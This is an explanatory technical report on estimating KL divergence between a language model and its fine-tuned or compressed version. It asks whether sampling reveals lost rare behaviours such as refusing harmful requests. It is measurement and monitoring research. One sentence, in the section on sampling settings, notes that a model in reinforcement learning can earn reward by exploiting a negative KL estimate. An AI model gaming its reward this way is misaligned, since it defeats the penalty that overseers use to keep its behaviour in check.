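# Estimating KL divergence between language models by sampling, and whether it reveals the loss of rare behaviours

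## Language models as probability distributions, and the divergence between them

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951. Researchers often use it to compare a large language model P with a modified version Q, made by training P further (fine-tuning) or by compressing it to run on cheaper hardware.

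Developers measure this drift during reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of fine-tuning that rewards outputs people like, because penalizing the divergence keeps the text fluent and prevents over-optimization of the reward (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*). They also measure it after fine-tuning or compression, as a check that takes little compute, to see how closely the model still matches the original.

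Some behaviours that should survive are rarely seen, though. Chat models decline harmful requests, for example, but hardly any ordinary text contains one. Suppose that P refuses 98% of harmful requests and Q refuses only 5%. Anyone who sends Q a few dozen of them will notice. It is much less clear that someone would detect the loss by only comparing the probabilities that the two models give to text P generates without a prompt. The rest of this report is about whether they would, but it first needs some definitions.

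### From tokens to the probability of a text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model, has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026, *Displacement Is Not Direction*). Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. To generate text, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end of the text.

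The probability of a whole text is then the product of its next-token probabilities. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2023) give the standard formula in their lecture notes, *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, and stress that the last factor must be the probability of the end token, which many papers omit. For example, suppose P assigns the three tokens of "I cannot help" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and then assigns the end token 0.5. The text has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.18. Without the last factor, the product would be 0.36, which is the total probability of all texts that begin with those words.

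Next-token probabilities do not always add up to a proper distribution over finite texts, because some of the probability can go to texts that never end. Cotterell and colleagues illustrate this with a coin: if the first toss is heads, every later toss is heads too, so half of the total probability is on a single endless sequence. Capping the length of texts removes the problem, and in practice there is always a cap. The same string can also usually be split into tokens in many ways. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) explains that the model's distribution is, strictly speaking, over token sequences, which software then decodes into characters. In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) estimated the effect of scoring only one of the possible sequences, and found a gap in log-likelihood of at most 0.5% in most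 cases. For comparing P with Q, it is simplest to let "text" mean a token sequence and to assume that both models share a vocabulary, as they normally do when one is derived from the other.

### The log-ratio and its average

For a single text x, the log-ratio is log P(x) minus log Q(x). Suppose Q gives "I cannot help" the token probabilities 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.0075. The text is 24 times as likely under P, so its log-ratio is ln 24, or about 3.18. The log-ratio is positive for texts that the modification has made less likely and negative for those it has made more likely.

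KL(P||Q) is the average log-ratio over texts drawn from P:

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ), summed over all texts x.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The definition works for any set of outcomes, so it also works for a crude one. If the response to a harmful request counts only as "refuse" or "comply", the running example gives

KL(P||Q) = 0.98 ln(0.98/0.05) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.95) ≈ 2.92 − 0.08 = 2.84 nats.

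Nearly all of this divergence comes from refusals, which have become about 20 times less likely. The second term is negative because compliance has become more likely, but compliance is so rare under P that the term barely changes the total.

Swapping the models changes the answer. KL(Q||P) averages over what Q does, so the 95% of cases where Q complies carry the weight:

KL(Q||P) = 0.05 ln(0.05/0.98) + 0.95 ln(0.95/0.02) ≈ 3.52 nats.

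Researchers use both directions. The penalty in reinforcement learning is KL(Q||P), because the samples come from Q, the model being trained. Comparisons made after a model has been changed more often use KL(P||Q), with the original model first. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses this direction to relate drift to the skills a model forgets in fine-tuning, and Nikolić and colleagues use it for compressed models. It suits a search for lost behaviour because it weights each output by its probability under the original model.

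The log-ratio ln(P(x)/Q(x)) can be positive or negative for an individual text, but its average under P, KL(P||Q), is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This follows from the inequality ln u ≤ u − 1, which is an equality only at u = 1. With u = Q(x)/P(x), the right-hand side averages to at most zero over texts drawn from P, so the average of ln(Q(x)/P(x)) is also at most zero. KL(P||Q) is the negative of that average, so it is at least zero.

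A computed KL divergence can still be negative when P and Q are very close, because the formula subtracts nearly equal quantities and the rounding errors can be larger than the small difference between them. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested the KL functions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, on pairs of simple distributions. In 32-bit arithmetic, over 85% of the results were off by at least 1% when the true value was near 0.0000001. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same problem appeared near 0.001, and the next-token divergences of a lightly compressed model may well be about that size. A divergence of 2.84 nats is far too large to be affected.

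At the other extreme, KL(P||Q) is infinite if Q gives probability zero to something that P can produce (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026, *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*). In the running example, if Q never refused, KL(P||Q) would be infinite, while KL(Q||P) would be only ln(1/0.02), about 3.9.

Language models seldom give any token a probability of exactly zero, because the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, makes every probability positive. Proofs often assume this too. For example, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) assumes that every text has positive probability under every model and that texts have a maximum length, which together keep the divergence finite. Zeros appear when people truncate the distributions. Nikolić and colleagues have a variant of the divergence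 that keeps only each model's k most likely tokens, and it would be infinite if a token on P's list were missing from Q's. They give the missing token a log-probability of −10, which keeps the result finite but makes it depend on that choice.

### A sum with too many terms

The divergence is defined as a sum over all texts, of which there are infinitely many. Limiting their length does not help much. With a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, there are about 62 billion two-token texts and more than 10^539 hundred-token texts. Amini and colleagues point out that efficient exact methods exist for some very simple language models, such as deterministic finite-state automata, but that nobody should expect one for neural networks. People therefore estimate the divergence from a sample of texts.

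The divergence at a single position, however, can be computed exactly and with little compute. Once the preceding tokens are fixed, each model assigns probabilities to 248,320 possible next tokens, and the divergence is a sum over those tokens.

### The chain rule, by token and by context

A rule connects the easy sum to the impossible one. The log of a product is a sum of logs, so the log-ratio of a text is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. For "I cannot help" the tokens contribute ln 3 and ln 8 and then twice zero, which again makes ln 24. Now take all the texts from P that share the same opening tokens, and average the log-ratio of the token that comes next. That average is, by definition, the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions after that opening. Adding up over positions gives

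KL(P||Q) = Σ P(s) × KL( P(next token | s) || Q(next token | s) ), summed over all openings s,

where P(s) is the probability that a text from P starts with s, and the empty opening, with probability one, is included. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) derives this for texts of a fixed length, and Amini and colleagues state it for texts of any length. The openings have to come from P. If they come from somewhere else, the sum is no longer KL(P||Q).

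The same rule works with bigger pieces. Split a text into a context c, such as a user's request, and a response r. In the form that Arnon and colleagues give for any pair of variables,

KL(P||Q) = KL over contexts + average, over contexts c drawn from P, of KL( P(r | c) || Q(r | c) ).

The first term measures how much the two models differ in the contexts they produce. The second measures how much their responses to the same context differ, weighting each context by how often P produces it. A harmful request that P rarely produces therefore gets little weight, even if Q's response to it has changed drastically.

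The refuse-or-comply simplification ignores differences in wording among refusals and among compliant responses. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) shows a related rule for texts sorted into groups. The full divergence equals the divergence between the group probabilities plus a non-negative term for differences inside the groups. In the running example, that term is 0.98 times the divergence between the two models' ways of refusing, plus 0.02 times the divergence between their ways of complying. The divergence between full responses is therefore at least 2.84 nats, and it is higher if Q's few remaining refusals are worded differently from P's.

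### Whole texts, prompts and averages per token

Papers use "the KL divergence between the models" for at least three different quantities, and they react very differently to a lost behaviour.

One is the divergence over whole texts, KL(P||Q) as defined above, without conditioning on a prompt. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (Bansal and Sanghavi, 2025) uses it to measure how far fine-tuning has moved a model, and estimates it from unprompted samples, which the model generates from only a start-of-text token.

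Conditional KL is the divergence between the two models' responses to a given context, or its average over a stated set of contexts. Sullivan and Koller define drift this way, reasoning that a model has no control over the prompts it receives. Both models then receive the same prompts, so the first term of the context rule is zero and only the responses contribute. The result therefore depends on the choice of prompts, even for the same two models. In the running example, the conditional KL is at least 2.84 nats if all the prompts are harmful requests, at least 1.42 if half are instead questions about recipes, on which P and Q agree exactly, and zero if all are about recipes. Shenfeld and colleagues use prompts from the task on which they fine-tuned the model, which is sensible for their purpose, but these may not include any request that P would refuse.

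The per-token average is the usual measure for compressed models. In their main version, Nikolić and colleagues run both models over passages of Wikipedia text, 512 tokens at a time, compute the next-token divergence at each scored position, and take the mean. This is convenient because it needs no generation. But the openings come from Wikipedia rather than from P, so multiplying the mean by the length of a text does not give KL(P||Q). They also have a version that scores only the tokens of responses to prompts, by default responses that the original model wrote. This version is much closer to conditional KL, except that it divides by the number of tokens and truncates to the top k.

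Dividing by the number of tokens can make a large change in behaviour look small. Suppose that responses beginning with "I" are refusals, those beginning with "Sure" are compliant, and P and Q continue in exactly the same way after the first token. The first token then accounts for all 2.84 nats. Averaged over a response of a hundred tokens, this is 0.028 nats per token, even though Q has almost entirely stopped refusing.

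In unprompted text sampled from P, harmful requests appear only as often as P generates them. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 samples contains one, a made-up figure that could be far higher or lower for a real model. The other 999 samples contain no harmful request, so any differences between P and Q there have nothing to do with refusal.

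## The average log-ratio: why it is unbiased and what breaks that

Because KL(P||Q) is an average over texts from P, anyone who can generate such texts can estimate it. Generate M texts x₁ to x_M from P, score each under both models, and average the log-ratios:

estimate = (1/M) Σ ( ln P(x_m) − ln Q(x_m) ), summed over the M texts.

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning an average estimated by random sampling, and it doesn't require generating any text from Q. The RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* implements it in a few lines of code, which generate the tokens, run both models over them, pick out the log-probability each model gave to each token, and subtract one model's total from the other's.

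### Unbiasedness and variance

The average log-ratio is an unbiased estimate of KL(P||Q). Each text comes from P, so the expected value of its log-ratio is KL(P||Q) by definition. The mean of M log-ratios has the same expected value for any M, including M = 1.

The formula for the estimate's variance also requires the texts to be independent of each other. The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances, so the average of M log-ratios has variance Var/M, where Var is the variance of a single text's log-ratio. The standard error is the square root of Var/M. Var is unknown in practice, so people use s, the standard deviation of the M observed log-ratios, and report the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × s/√M as a 95% confidence interval.

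In the running example, a refusal has a log-ratio of ln(0.98/0.05) ≈ 2.98 and a compliant response has ln(0.02/0.95) ≈ −3.86. The variance is 0.98 × 0.02 × (2.98 + 3.86)² ≈ 0.92, so the standard deviation is 0.96. If 196 of 200 responses are refusals, the estimate is 2.84, its standard error is 0.07, and the confidence interval runs from 2.71 to 2.97.

Amini and colleagues measured the spread on a version of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. They used 512 review openings as prompts, generated 4,000 continuations of each from the fine-tuned model, and estimated its divergence from the original, KL(Q||P) in the present notation, at 6.76 nats. The estimate averaged over all the prompts had a standard deviation of 0.16 with one continuation per prompt and 0.05 with ten, which matches the 1/√M decline in the formula. If the 512 contributions were independent, the estimate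 from a single continuation would have a standard deviation of about 0.16 × √512 ≈ 3.6, more than half of the divergence itself.

The ten responses to each prompt have more in common than responses to different prompts. If the goal is an average over prompts in general, treating all 5,120 log-ratios as independent therefore usually makes the confidence interval too narrow. It is safer to average the log-ratios within each prompt and compute the standard error from the 512 averages.

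An unbiased estimate of the KL divergence does not guarantee an unbiased gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the weights). *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that if developers add the plain log-ratio directly to the loss as a penalty, its gradient averages exactly zero. The penalty then has no systematic effect, and in the paper's experiments it sometimes made training unstable.

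### Why an estimate can be negative

In the running example, a single sampled response has a 2% chance of being compliant, and the estimate is then −3.86, although the true value is 2.84. With two responses, one compliant response makes the average −0.44, so about 4% of estimates are negative. With three, the average is negative only if at least two are compliant, which happens about 0.1% of the time.

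Negative estimates are much more common when P and Q are close, as they usually are after light compression. This is because the average of Q(x)/P(x) over texts from P is always one. If L is the log-ratio, then Q(x)/P(x) = e^(−L), which is about 1 − L + L²/2 when L is small. For this to average one, the average of L must be about half the average of L². So when the models are close, the divergence is roughly half the variance of the log-ratio.

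As the divergence gets smaller, the noise shrinks more slowly. At a divergence of 0.001 nats, the log-ratio of a single text has a standard deviation of about 0.045, which is 45 times the mean. An average over 100 texts would be negative about 41% of the time, and reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value would take 200,000 texts. Setting negative estimates to zero is a bad idea, because it removes errors in only one direction and so biases the estimator upward. Other estimators, such as k3, are never negative.

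### Drawing from the distribution that is scored

The proof assumes that the texts are sampled from P, the same distribution whose probabilities appear in the log-ratio. Ordinary generation settings often violate this assumption.

Temperature is one such setting. Software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before computing probabilities, so values above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it. A temperature of 2 changes the odds of refusing versus complying from 98:2 to 87.5:12.5. If the log-ratios still use the original probabilities, they average 2.12 instead of 2.84.

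Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches p, and discards the rest. If a single token determines whether the model refuses or complies, a top-p of 0.9 removes the 2% branch entirely. Every sample is then a refusal, and the estimate is 2.98. The error is small here, but the observed standard deviation is zero, so the confidence interval has zero width and excludes the true value.

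The error can also have the opposite sign. In a different pair of models, P refuses a mildly risky request 2% of the time and Q only 0.1%. The true divergence is 0.041 nats, and it comes from the refusals. Sampling with top-p at 0.9 never draws a refusal, so every log-ratio is ln(0.98/0.999), or −0.019, and drawing more samples does not change the estimate.

Scoring the truncated distributions instead gives a valid estimate of a different divergence. In the running example, truncating only P gives refusals probability one, and the divergence is ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.00. If Q is also truncated in the same way, it keeps only compliance, and the divergence is infinite.

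Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns about this in reinforcement learning, where the consequences are worse. Top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens, and a minimum length, which bans the end token until the text is long enough, can both make the measured divergence negative. Since the trainer subtracts the divergence from the reward, a model can then earn reward by exploiting the sampling error. The FAQ recommends switching off top-k, top-p and the minimum length.

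*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists further ways in which the scored distribution differs from the sampled one, including selection after generation. If a pipeline filters responses by their reward, or sets long ones aside to finish later, the remaining batch is no longer a sample from the model. A time limit could have this effect in a drift measurement, because compliant answers are likely to be longer than refusals. Dropping unfinished responses would therefore remove much the same branch as top-p does.

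Using texts from some other source breaks the estimate more thoroughly. If the texts come from a distribution D, such as a collection of web pages, the average log-ratio estimates KL(D||Q) − KL(D||P), assuming both are finite. This difference measures how much better P predicts D than Q does. It is zero if the two models predict D equally well, however much they differ from each other, and negative if Q predicts D better. In the running example, a dataset with equal numbers of refusals and compliant answers would give −0.44.

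TorchRL, PyTorch's library for reinforcement learning, has a function that computes k3 for each token, and its documentation addresses this mistake. According to PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, the result is unbiased only if the tokens are sampled from the distribution whose log-probabilities are passed as log_prob. On tokens from any other source, the result is still non-negative, but "it no longer estimates either KL divergence". A non-negative number is easier to mistake for a real divergence than −0.44 is. The problem has also occurred in practice. Li and colleagues report training collapses that a KL measured on another model's openings did not detect.

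### Length caps and zero probabilities

A cap on length changes what the average estimates. Hugging Face's recommended settings, for example, stop after 32 new tokens. If generation stops at N tokens and both models score only those tokens, the average estimates the divergence between their distributions over the first N tokens. By the chain rule, the full divergence is this plus the contributions of later positions, which are never negative. The capped divergence is therefore at most the full divergence, although an individual estimate of it can exceed the full divergence by chance.

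How much of the divergence a token cap misses depends on where the models differ. If the first token decides between refusing and complying, a cap of one token captures all 2.84 nats. If both models first write 200 tokens of reasoning with identical probabilities and then decide, a cap of 100 tokens gives an estimate of exactly zero. Adding an end token to a text that was cut off and scoring it as complete is also a mistake, because P never drew that token.

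The divergence is infinite if Q cannot produce everything that P can, but a finite sample may not reveal this. Suppose P complies 2% of the time and Q has been changed so that it never does. There is a 36% chance that 50 responses from P are all refusals, in which case the estimate would be ln(0.98/1), about −0.02. A single compliant response would make the estimate infinite. An output that Q can produce but P cannot causes no problem, because it never appears in the sample and contributes nothing to KL(P||Q).

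### Tokenizers and inference programs

If P and Q have different tokenizers, Q cannot score the tokens P drew, so people have to decode the text and retokenize it for Q. The log-ratio then compares one tokenization under P with another under Q, and ignores all other tokenizations of the same string. A text of a few hundred tokens may have a log-probability of −500 nats, so the gap of up to 0.5% in log-likelihood that Chirkova and colleagues found could be as much as 2.5 nats, nearly as large as the whole divergence in the running example. The two models' errors may partly cancel, but this is not guaranteed.

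This can happen even with a shared tokenizer. A model may generate "refusing" as two tokens, "ref" and "using", while the tokenizer encodes the finished text as a single token. Li and colleagues solve this by saving the token IDs and passing them to the scoring program.

The scoring program is another source of error. Developers often generate text with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, and compute probabilities with separate training software. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, because they round differently and add numbers in a different order. The gap is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks are used,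 and the effect spreads through the later layers. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found positions where the two programs ranked different tokens as most likely.

If the program that generates the texts supplies P's log-probabilities and a different program supplies Q's, any differences between the programs' calculations enter the log-ratio. If these averaged 0.001 nats per token, for example, a model compared with itself would show a spurious divergence of 1 nat on a thousand-token text. One can check for this error by scoring P's texts under P in the second program and subtracting the result from the first program's log-probabilities.

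The simplest fix is to score both models with the same program. This leaves a small mismatch between the P that generated the tokens and the P that scores them, which engineers can also remove. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* describes matrix routines that always add in the same order, and reports zero difference between vLLM and a common training program. For a compressed model, it is less clear which differences are spurious, because low-precision arithmetic may be part of the change people want to measure.

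### Reweighting samples from a third model

Sometimes the available texts come from a third model R, such as an earlier checkpoint. They can still give an unbiased estimate if each log-ratio is multiplied by a weight, P(x)/R(x):

KL(P||Q) = average, over texts x drawn from R, of ( P(x)/R(x) ) × ln( P(x)/Q(x) ).

The R(x) in the average cancels the R(x) in the weight. This is importance sampling, which Amini and colleagues give in this form for samples from an outdated version of a model in training. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that the same weight corrects any unbiased sampled estimator. R must be able to produce every text that P can, except those whose log-ratio is zero. The guarantee covers only the average itself. *DISA* (2026) shows that the logarithm of a reweighted average is biased downward.

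This weighting increases the variance. If R refuses half the time, refusals get a weight of 1.96 and compliant responses 0.04. The weighted log-ratios are 5.83 and −0.15, which correctly average 2.84, but their standard deviation is 2.99 instead of 0.96, so the same precision takes about ten times as many samples. If the texts come from Q, it takes about 177 times as many, because the estimate depends almost entirely on the 5% of responses that are refusals, each with a weight of 19.6.

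Longer texts make this much worse, because the weight of a text is the product of its tokens' ratios. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that the method needs roughly exp(KL(P||R)) samples, provided that the log of the weight stays close to its average. The paper illustrates this with coin flips, which can stand in for tokens. If R flips a fair coin and P flips one that lands heads 70% of the time, the divergence is 0.082 nats per flip, so 100 flips need around 3,700 samples and 200 flips need around 14 million. The variance of the weight suggests an even larger number for 100 flips, 2.8 million, because extremely rare sequences dominate it.

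Reweighting can also reduce the number of samples needed. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule for estimating the probability of a rare event. The rule uses the divergence between R and the part of P in which the event occurs. If 1 in 1,000 of P's texts contains a harmful request, estimating that share from P takes on the order of 1,000 texts. If R puts the same kinds of request into half of its texts, the threshold falls to about 2.

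Shah and colleagues note that practitioners commonly weight each token by its own ratio instead, because whole-text weights are so unstable. Yu and colleagues point out that this corrects only the choice of the next token after a given opening, and the openings still come from R. Some of the variance problem also remains. On a mixture-of-experts model after reinforcement learning, Yu and colleagues' bound on the squared error was more than twenty times as large with exact token weights as with no correction. Developers therefore cap the weights and accept some bias.

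### Unbiased and reliable are different things

An unbiased estimator is right on average, but every individual estimate can still be far from the true value. Suppose P writes 1% of its responses in Welsh and Q almost never does, so that each Welsh response has a log-ratio of 300 nats (3 nats per token over 100 tokens). The models otherwise agree. The true divergence is then about 3 nats, and estimates from many samples of 50 responses would average to that. But 61% of those samples contain no Welsh and give an estimate of about zero, while samples with one Welsh response give about 6 nats and samples with two give about 12.

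The standard error can't be used to detect this problem, because it is calculated from the same sample. If the sample contains no Welsh response, all the log-ratios are nearly identical and the confidence interval is very narrow and close to zero. The 1.96 in the formula is valid only if the average follows a normal distribution, which here would take thousands of responses.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a version of this for reweighted samples. For any tolerance, the variance estimated from the sample will probably fall below it by some fixed sample size, however different the two distributions are. The sample size in their proof is impractically large, so the theorem is mainly of theoretical interest. But their simulation with 100 coin flips shows the same problem at ordinary sample sizes. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, even where the actual error was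 large.

They suggest looking at the largest weight as a share of the total. If that share is below, say, 1% on average over repeated samples, the sample is probably big enough. They also give a case where this check fails. R picks uniformly from a very long list of items, while P picks one particular item about half the time. Until that item turns up in the sample, all the weights are equal and the check detects no problem. Similarly, a batch of unprompted texts would look normal if it contained no harmful requests.

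## Estimators with lower variance

Researchers have looked for estimators that use the same texts as the average log-ratio but vary less, especially when P and Q are close.

### Schulman's three estimators

The best-known alternatives come from a blog post by the reinforcement learning researcher John Schulman. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three functions of the ratio r = Q(x)/P(x), where x is a text from P:

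k1 = −ln r

k2 = (ln r)² / 2

k3 = (r − 1) − ln r

Schulman writes q for the distribution he samples from and p for the other one, so his formulas look reversed next to these.

k1 is just the log-ratio, and averaging it gives the plain estimate. k2 is half the square of the log-ratio. It is never negative, and it works well if P and Q are close, because the divergence is then roughly half the average squared log-ratio. Schulman explains this with f-divergences, a family of measures that average some function f of r. If two of these functions have the same second derivative at r = 1, the resulting divergences are nearly equal for distributions that are close together. The functions for k1 and k2 both have a second derivative of 1 there. (Strictly, f has to be convex, and half the squared logarithm is convex only up to r = e, but the approximation depends only on ratios near 1.)

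The approximation fails when r is far from 1. In the running example, a refusal has r = 0.051 and a compliant response has r = 47.5, so k2 is 4.43 for a refusal and 7.45 for compliance. The mean of k2 is 4.49, which is 58% above the true value of 2.84. Its standard deviation is only 0.42, less than half that of k1, so the estimate looks precise even though it is wrong. If 196 of 200 responses are refusals, the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.43 to 4.55, well above the true value.

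### The control variate in k3

k3 is k1 plus r − 1. Since r averages one over texts from P, adding r − 1 leaves the expected value unchanged, but it can cancel some of the noise. A text with an unusually low log-ratio has a high r, so r − 1 is positive when k1 is too low. Statisticians call this kind of quantity a control variate: its average is known, and it is correlated with the quantity they want to estimate.

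k3 is also never negative, because ln r is at most r − 1. On a graph, k3 is the vertical distance between the logarithm and its tangent at r = 1. An average of k3 values therefore can't be negative either, however small the sample.

There is no need to add exactly one times r − 1. Any multiple λ gives an unbiased estimator, k1 + λ(r − 1), with λ = 0 for k1 and λ = 1 for k3. Amini and colleagues show that the covariance of k1 and r is minus the sum of the two KL divergences, so the variance for a single text is

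Var(k1) + λ² Var(r) − 2λ ( KL(P||Q) + KL(Q||P) ).

This is smallest at

λ* = ( KL(P||Q) + KL(Q||P) ) / Var(r).

The best coefficient, λ*, reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between k1 and r. Schulman chose λ = 1 because λ* is hard to calculate and λ = 1 guarantees a non-negative estimate. But the variance is a parabola in λ, so λ = 1 gives a lower variance than λ = 0 only if λ* is greater than 1/2.

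In the running example, the two divergences add up to 6.36 and the variance of r is 44.1, so λ* is only 0.14. With λ = 1, the correction is about seven times too large:

| Estimator | Refusal | Compliant response | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 2.98 | −3.86 | 2.84 | 0.96 |
| k2 | 4.43 | 7.45 | 4.49 | 0.42 |
| k3 | 2.03 | 42.64 | 2.84 | 5.69 |

k3 has the right mean, but it needs about 35 times as many samples as k1 for the same precision. The few compliant responses cause this, because they are rare under P and 47.5 times as likely under Q. With 50 responses, the k3 estimate is 2.03 if none is compliant, 2.84 if one is and 3.65 if two are. So the estimator that people choose for its low variance does much worse than the plain average when Q has stopped refusing.

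With λ = 0.14 the variance would be zero, but only because there are two outcomes and a straight line can always pass through two points. Real responses have many values of r. The best λ is also unknown in practice, so people estimate it from a pilot sample, which contains no information about it if none of the sampled responses are compliant.

k3 also depends on a condition that k1 does not need. P must give some probability to everything that Q can produce, or r will average less than one. Suppose P never complied. The true divergence would be ln(1/0.05), about 3.00, and k1 would give that value every time. k3 would always give 2.05. The missing 0.95 is the probability that Q complies.

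This suggests a check that needs no extra data. In any sample, the average k3 minus the average k1 equals the average r minus one, which should be close to zero. If all 50 responses are refusals, the average r is 0.05, so Q must put most of its probability on responses that the sample doesn't contain. But the check works only for things that Q has started doing. In the earlier example of a model that stops writing Welsh, a sample with no Welsh has an average r of about 1.01, which is too close to one to reveal the loss.

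### When k3 helps

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. With means 0.1 apart, the true divergence is 0.005 nats. The estimator's standard deviation was 20 times that value for k1 but only 1.42 times for k3. With means 1 apart, the true divergence is 0.5 nats, and k3's advantage nearly disappeared. Its standard deviation was 1.7 times the true value, compared with 2 times for k1. The bias of k2 rose from 0.2% of the true value in the first case to 25% in the second.

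For pairs like these with divergence D, the variance of k1 is 2D and the variance of k3 is e^(2D) − 1 − 2D. The two variances are equal when D is about 0.63 nats, and above that k3 quickly gets worse. At 4.5 nats, the standard deviation is 3 for k1 and 90 for k3.

At the small divergences that light compression might produce, k3 can need far fewer texts than k1. For a divergence of 0.001 nats, reaching a standard error of 10% takes 200,000 texts with k1 and, if the log-ratios are roughly normal, about 200 with k3.

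Refusal rates show the same pattern. If P refuses 98% of harmful requests and Q refuses 97%, the standard deviation is 0.058 for k1 and 0.013 for k3, so k3 needs about a nineteenth as many samples for the same precision. The standard deviation of k3 is lower only if Q refuses at least about 93% of the requests.

k3 helps only if P and Q are close on individual texts. A small average divergence is not enough. Suppose 1 in 1,000 unprompted texts contains a harmful request, and the models differ only in how they respond to these requests. The divergence over whole texts is then less than 0.003 nats, but k3 has twice the standard deviation of k1.

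k3 does not do badly with every lost behaviour, though. In the earlier example of a mildly risky request, which P refuses 2% of the time and Q 0.1%, the standard deviation is 0.42 for k1 and 0.29 for k3. The refusals that Q has lost have an r of 0.05, and r can't go below zero, so they can't make r − 1 very large. The trouble comes from responses that P rarely gives and Q often does.

### Whole texts and single tokens

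Training programs seldom calculate k3 from the probability of a whole text. They usually calculate it for each token and add up the results, as Shah and colleagues do:

Σ ( r_t − 1 − ln r_t ), summed over the tokens of the text,

where r_t is the token's probability under Q divided by its probability under P, given the tokens before it. After any opening, r_t averages one over next tokens from P, so the sum is also an unbiased estimate of KL(P||Q).

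The two versions of k3 contain the same log-ratio but different control variates. For a whole text, r is the product of all the r_t and can be enormous. The token version adds the r_t instead. In an idealized example, a divergence of 6.76 nats is spread evenly over 100 tokens, whose log-ratios are independent and normally distributed. The standard deviation is then 3.7 for k1, about 1 for k3 summed over tokens, and about 860 for k3 on the whole text.

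Summing over tokens doesn't reduce the variance if the models differ at only one token. If the first token determines whether the model refuses or complies, r_t is 47.5 for the compliant opening and 1 at every later position, so the standard deviation is again 5.69.

Diffusion language models don't allow a choice between the versions, because they fill in masked tokens over several steps, in no fixed order, and so have no probability for each token given only the tokens before it. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore used an approximate log-probability for the whole text in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*. They argue that k3 is unstable here because it contains an exponential of a difference that grows with the length of the text. When they trained on Sudoku puzzles, the reward stayed low with k3 and collapsed to zero midway through with k1.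 Training with k2 was stable and reached the highest reward. But this tested training with approximate probabilities, so it isn't direct evidence about which estimator measures a divergence best.

In reinforcement learning, where Q writes the texts and the penalty is KL(Q||P), an estimator with an unbiased value can still have a biased gradient. Changing Q's weights changes both the log-ratio of each text and the chance of drawing it, but software that differentiates the estimate for texts already drawn accounts only for the change in the log-ratio. *EMA Policy Gradient* reports that, for single tokens, k1 has the right value but a gradient that averages zero, k2 has the wrong value but the right gradient, and k3 has the right value but the gradient of KL(P||Q), the divergence in the other direction. Multiplying k3 by the token's probability divided by a frozen copy of that probability corrects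 the gradient, and because this factor equals one, the value stays the same. Shah and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems and found that k3 gave stable training as part of the loss but caused collapses as part of the reward. The best results came from k1 in the reward, the only one of their four set-ups with an unbiased gradient for the whole-text divergence. With this set-up and a weak penalty, one model scored on average 6% better on mathematics than with k3 in the loss, and 19% better on science questions outside its training domain. These gradient problems are no reason to avoid k1 or k3 when measuring drift, which requires only the value.

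### Averaging over every possible next token

All of these estimators use only the token sampled at each position. Amini and colleagues instead use the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions.

The plain estimate adds up the log-ratios of the drawn tokens. The new one keeps each opening s_t of the text but replaces the log-ratio of the token drawn after it by the average over all the tokens that P could have drawn, which is the next-token divergence. The text then contributes

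Σ KL( P(next token | s_t) || Q(next token | s_t) ), summed over its openings.

Averaging this sum over the M sampled texts gives the estimate. The method, called Rao-Blackwellization, replaces a random quantity with its average given part of the randomness. The sampled tokens affect the estimate only by determining which openings the sum includes.

In the earlier example, "I cannot help", the first two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 under P, and 0.3 and 0.1 under Q. If only one other token is possible at each position, and the models give identical probabilities from then on, the next-token divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.79 at the first position and 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36 at the second. The text therefore contributes 2.16 nats to the new estimate, compared with a log-ratio of 3.18.

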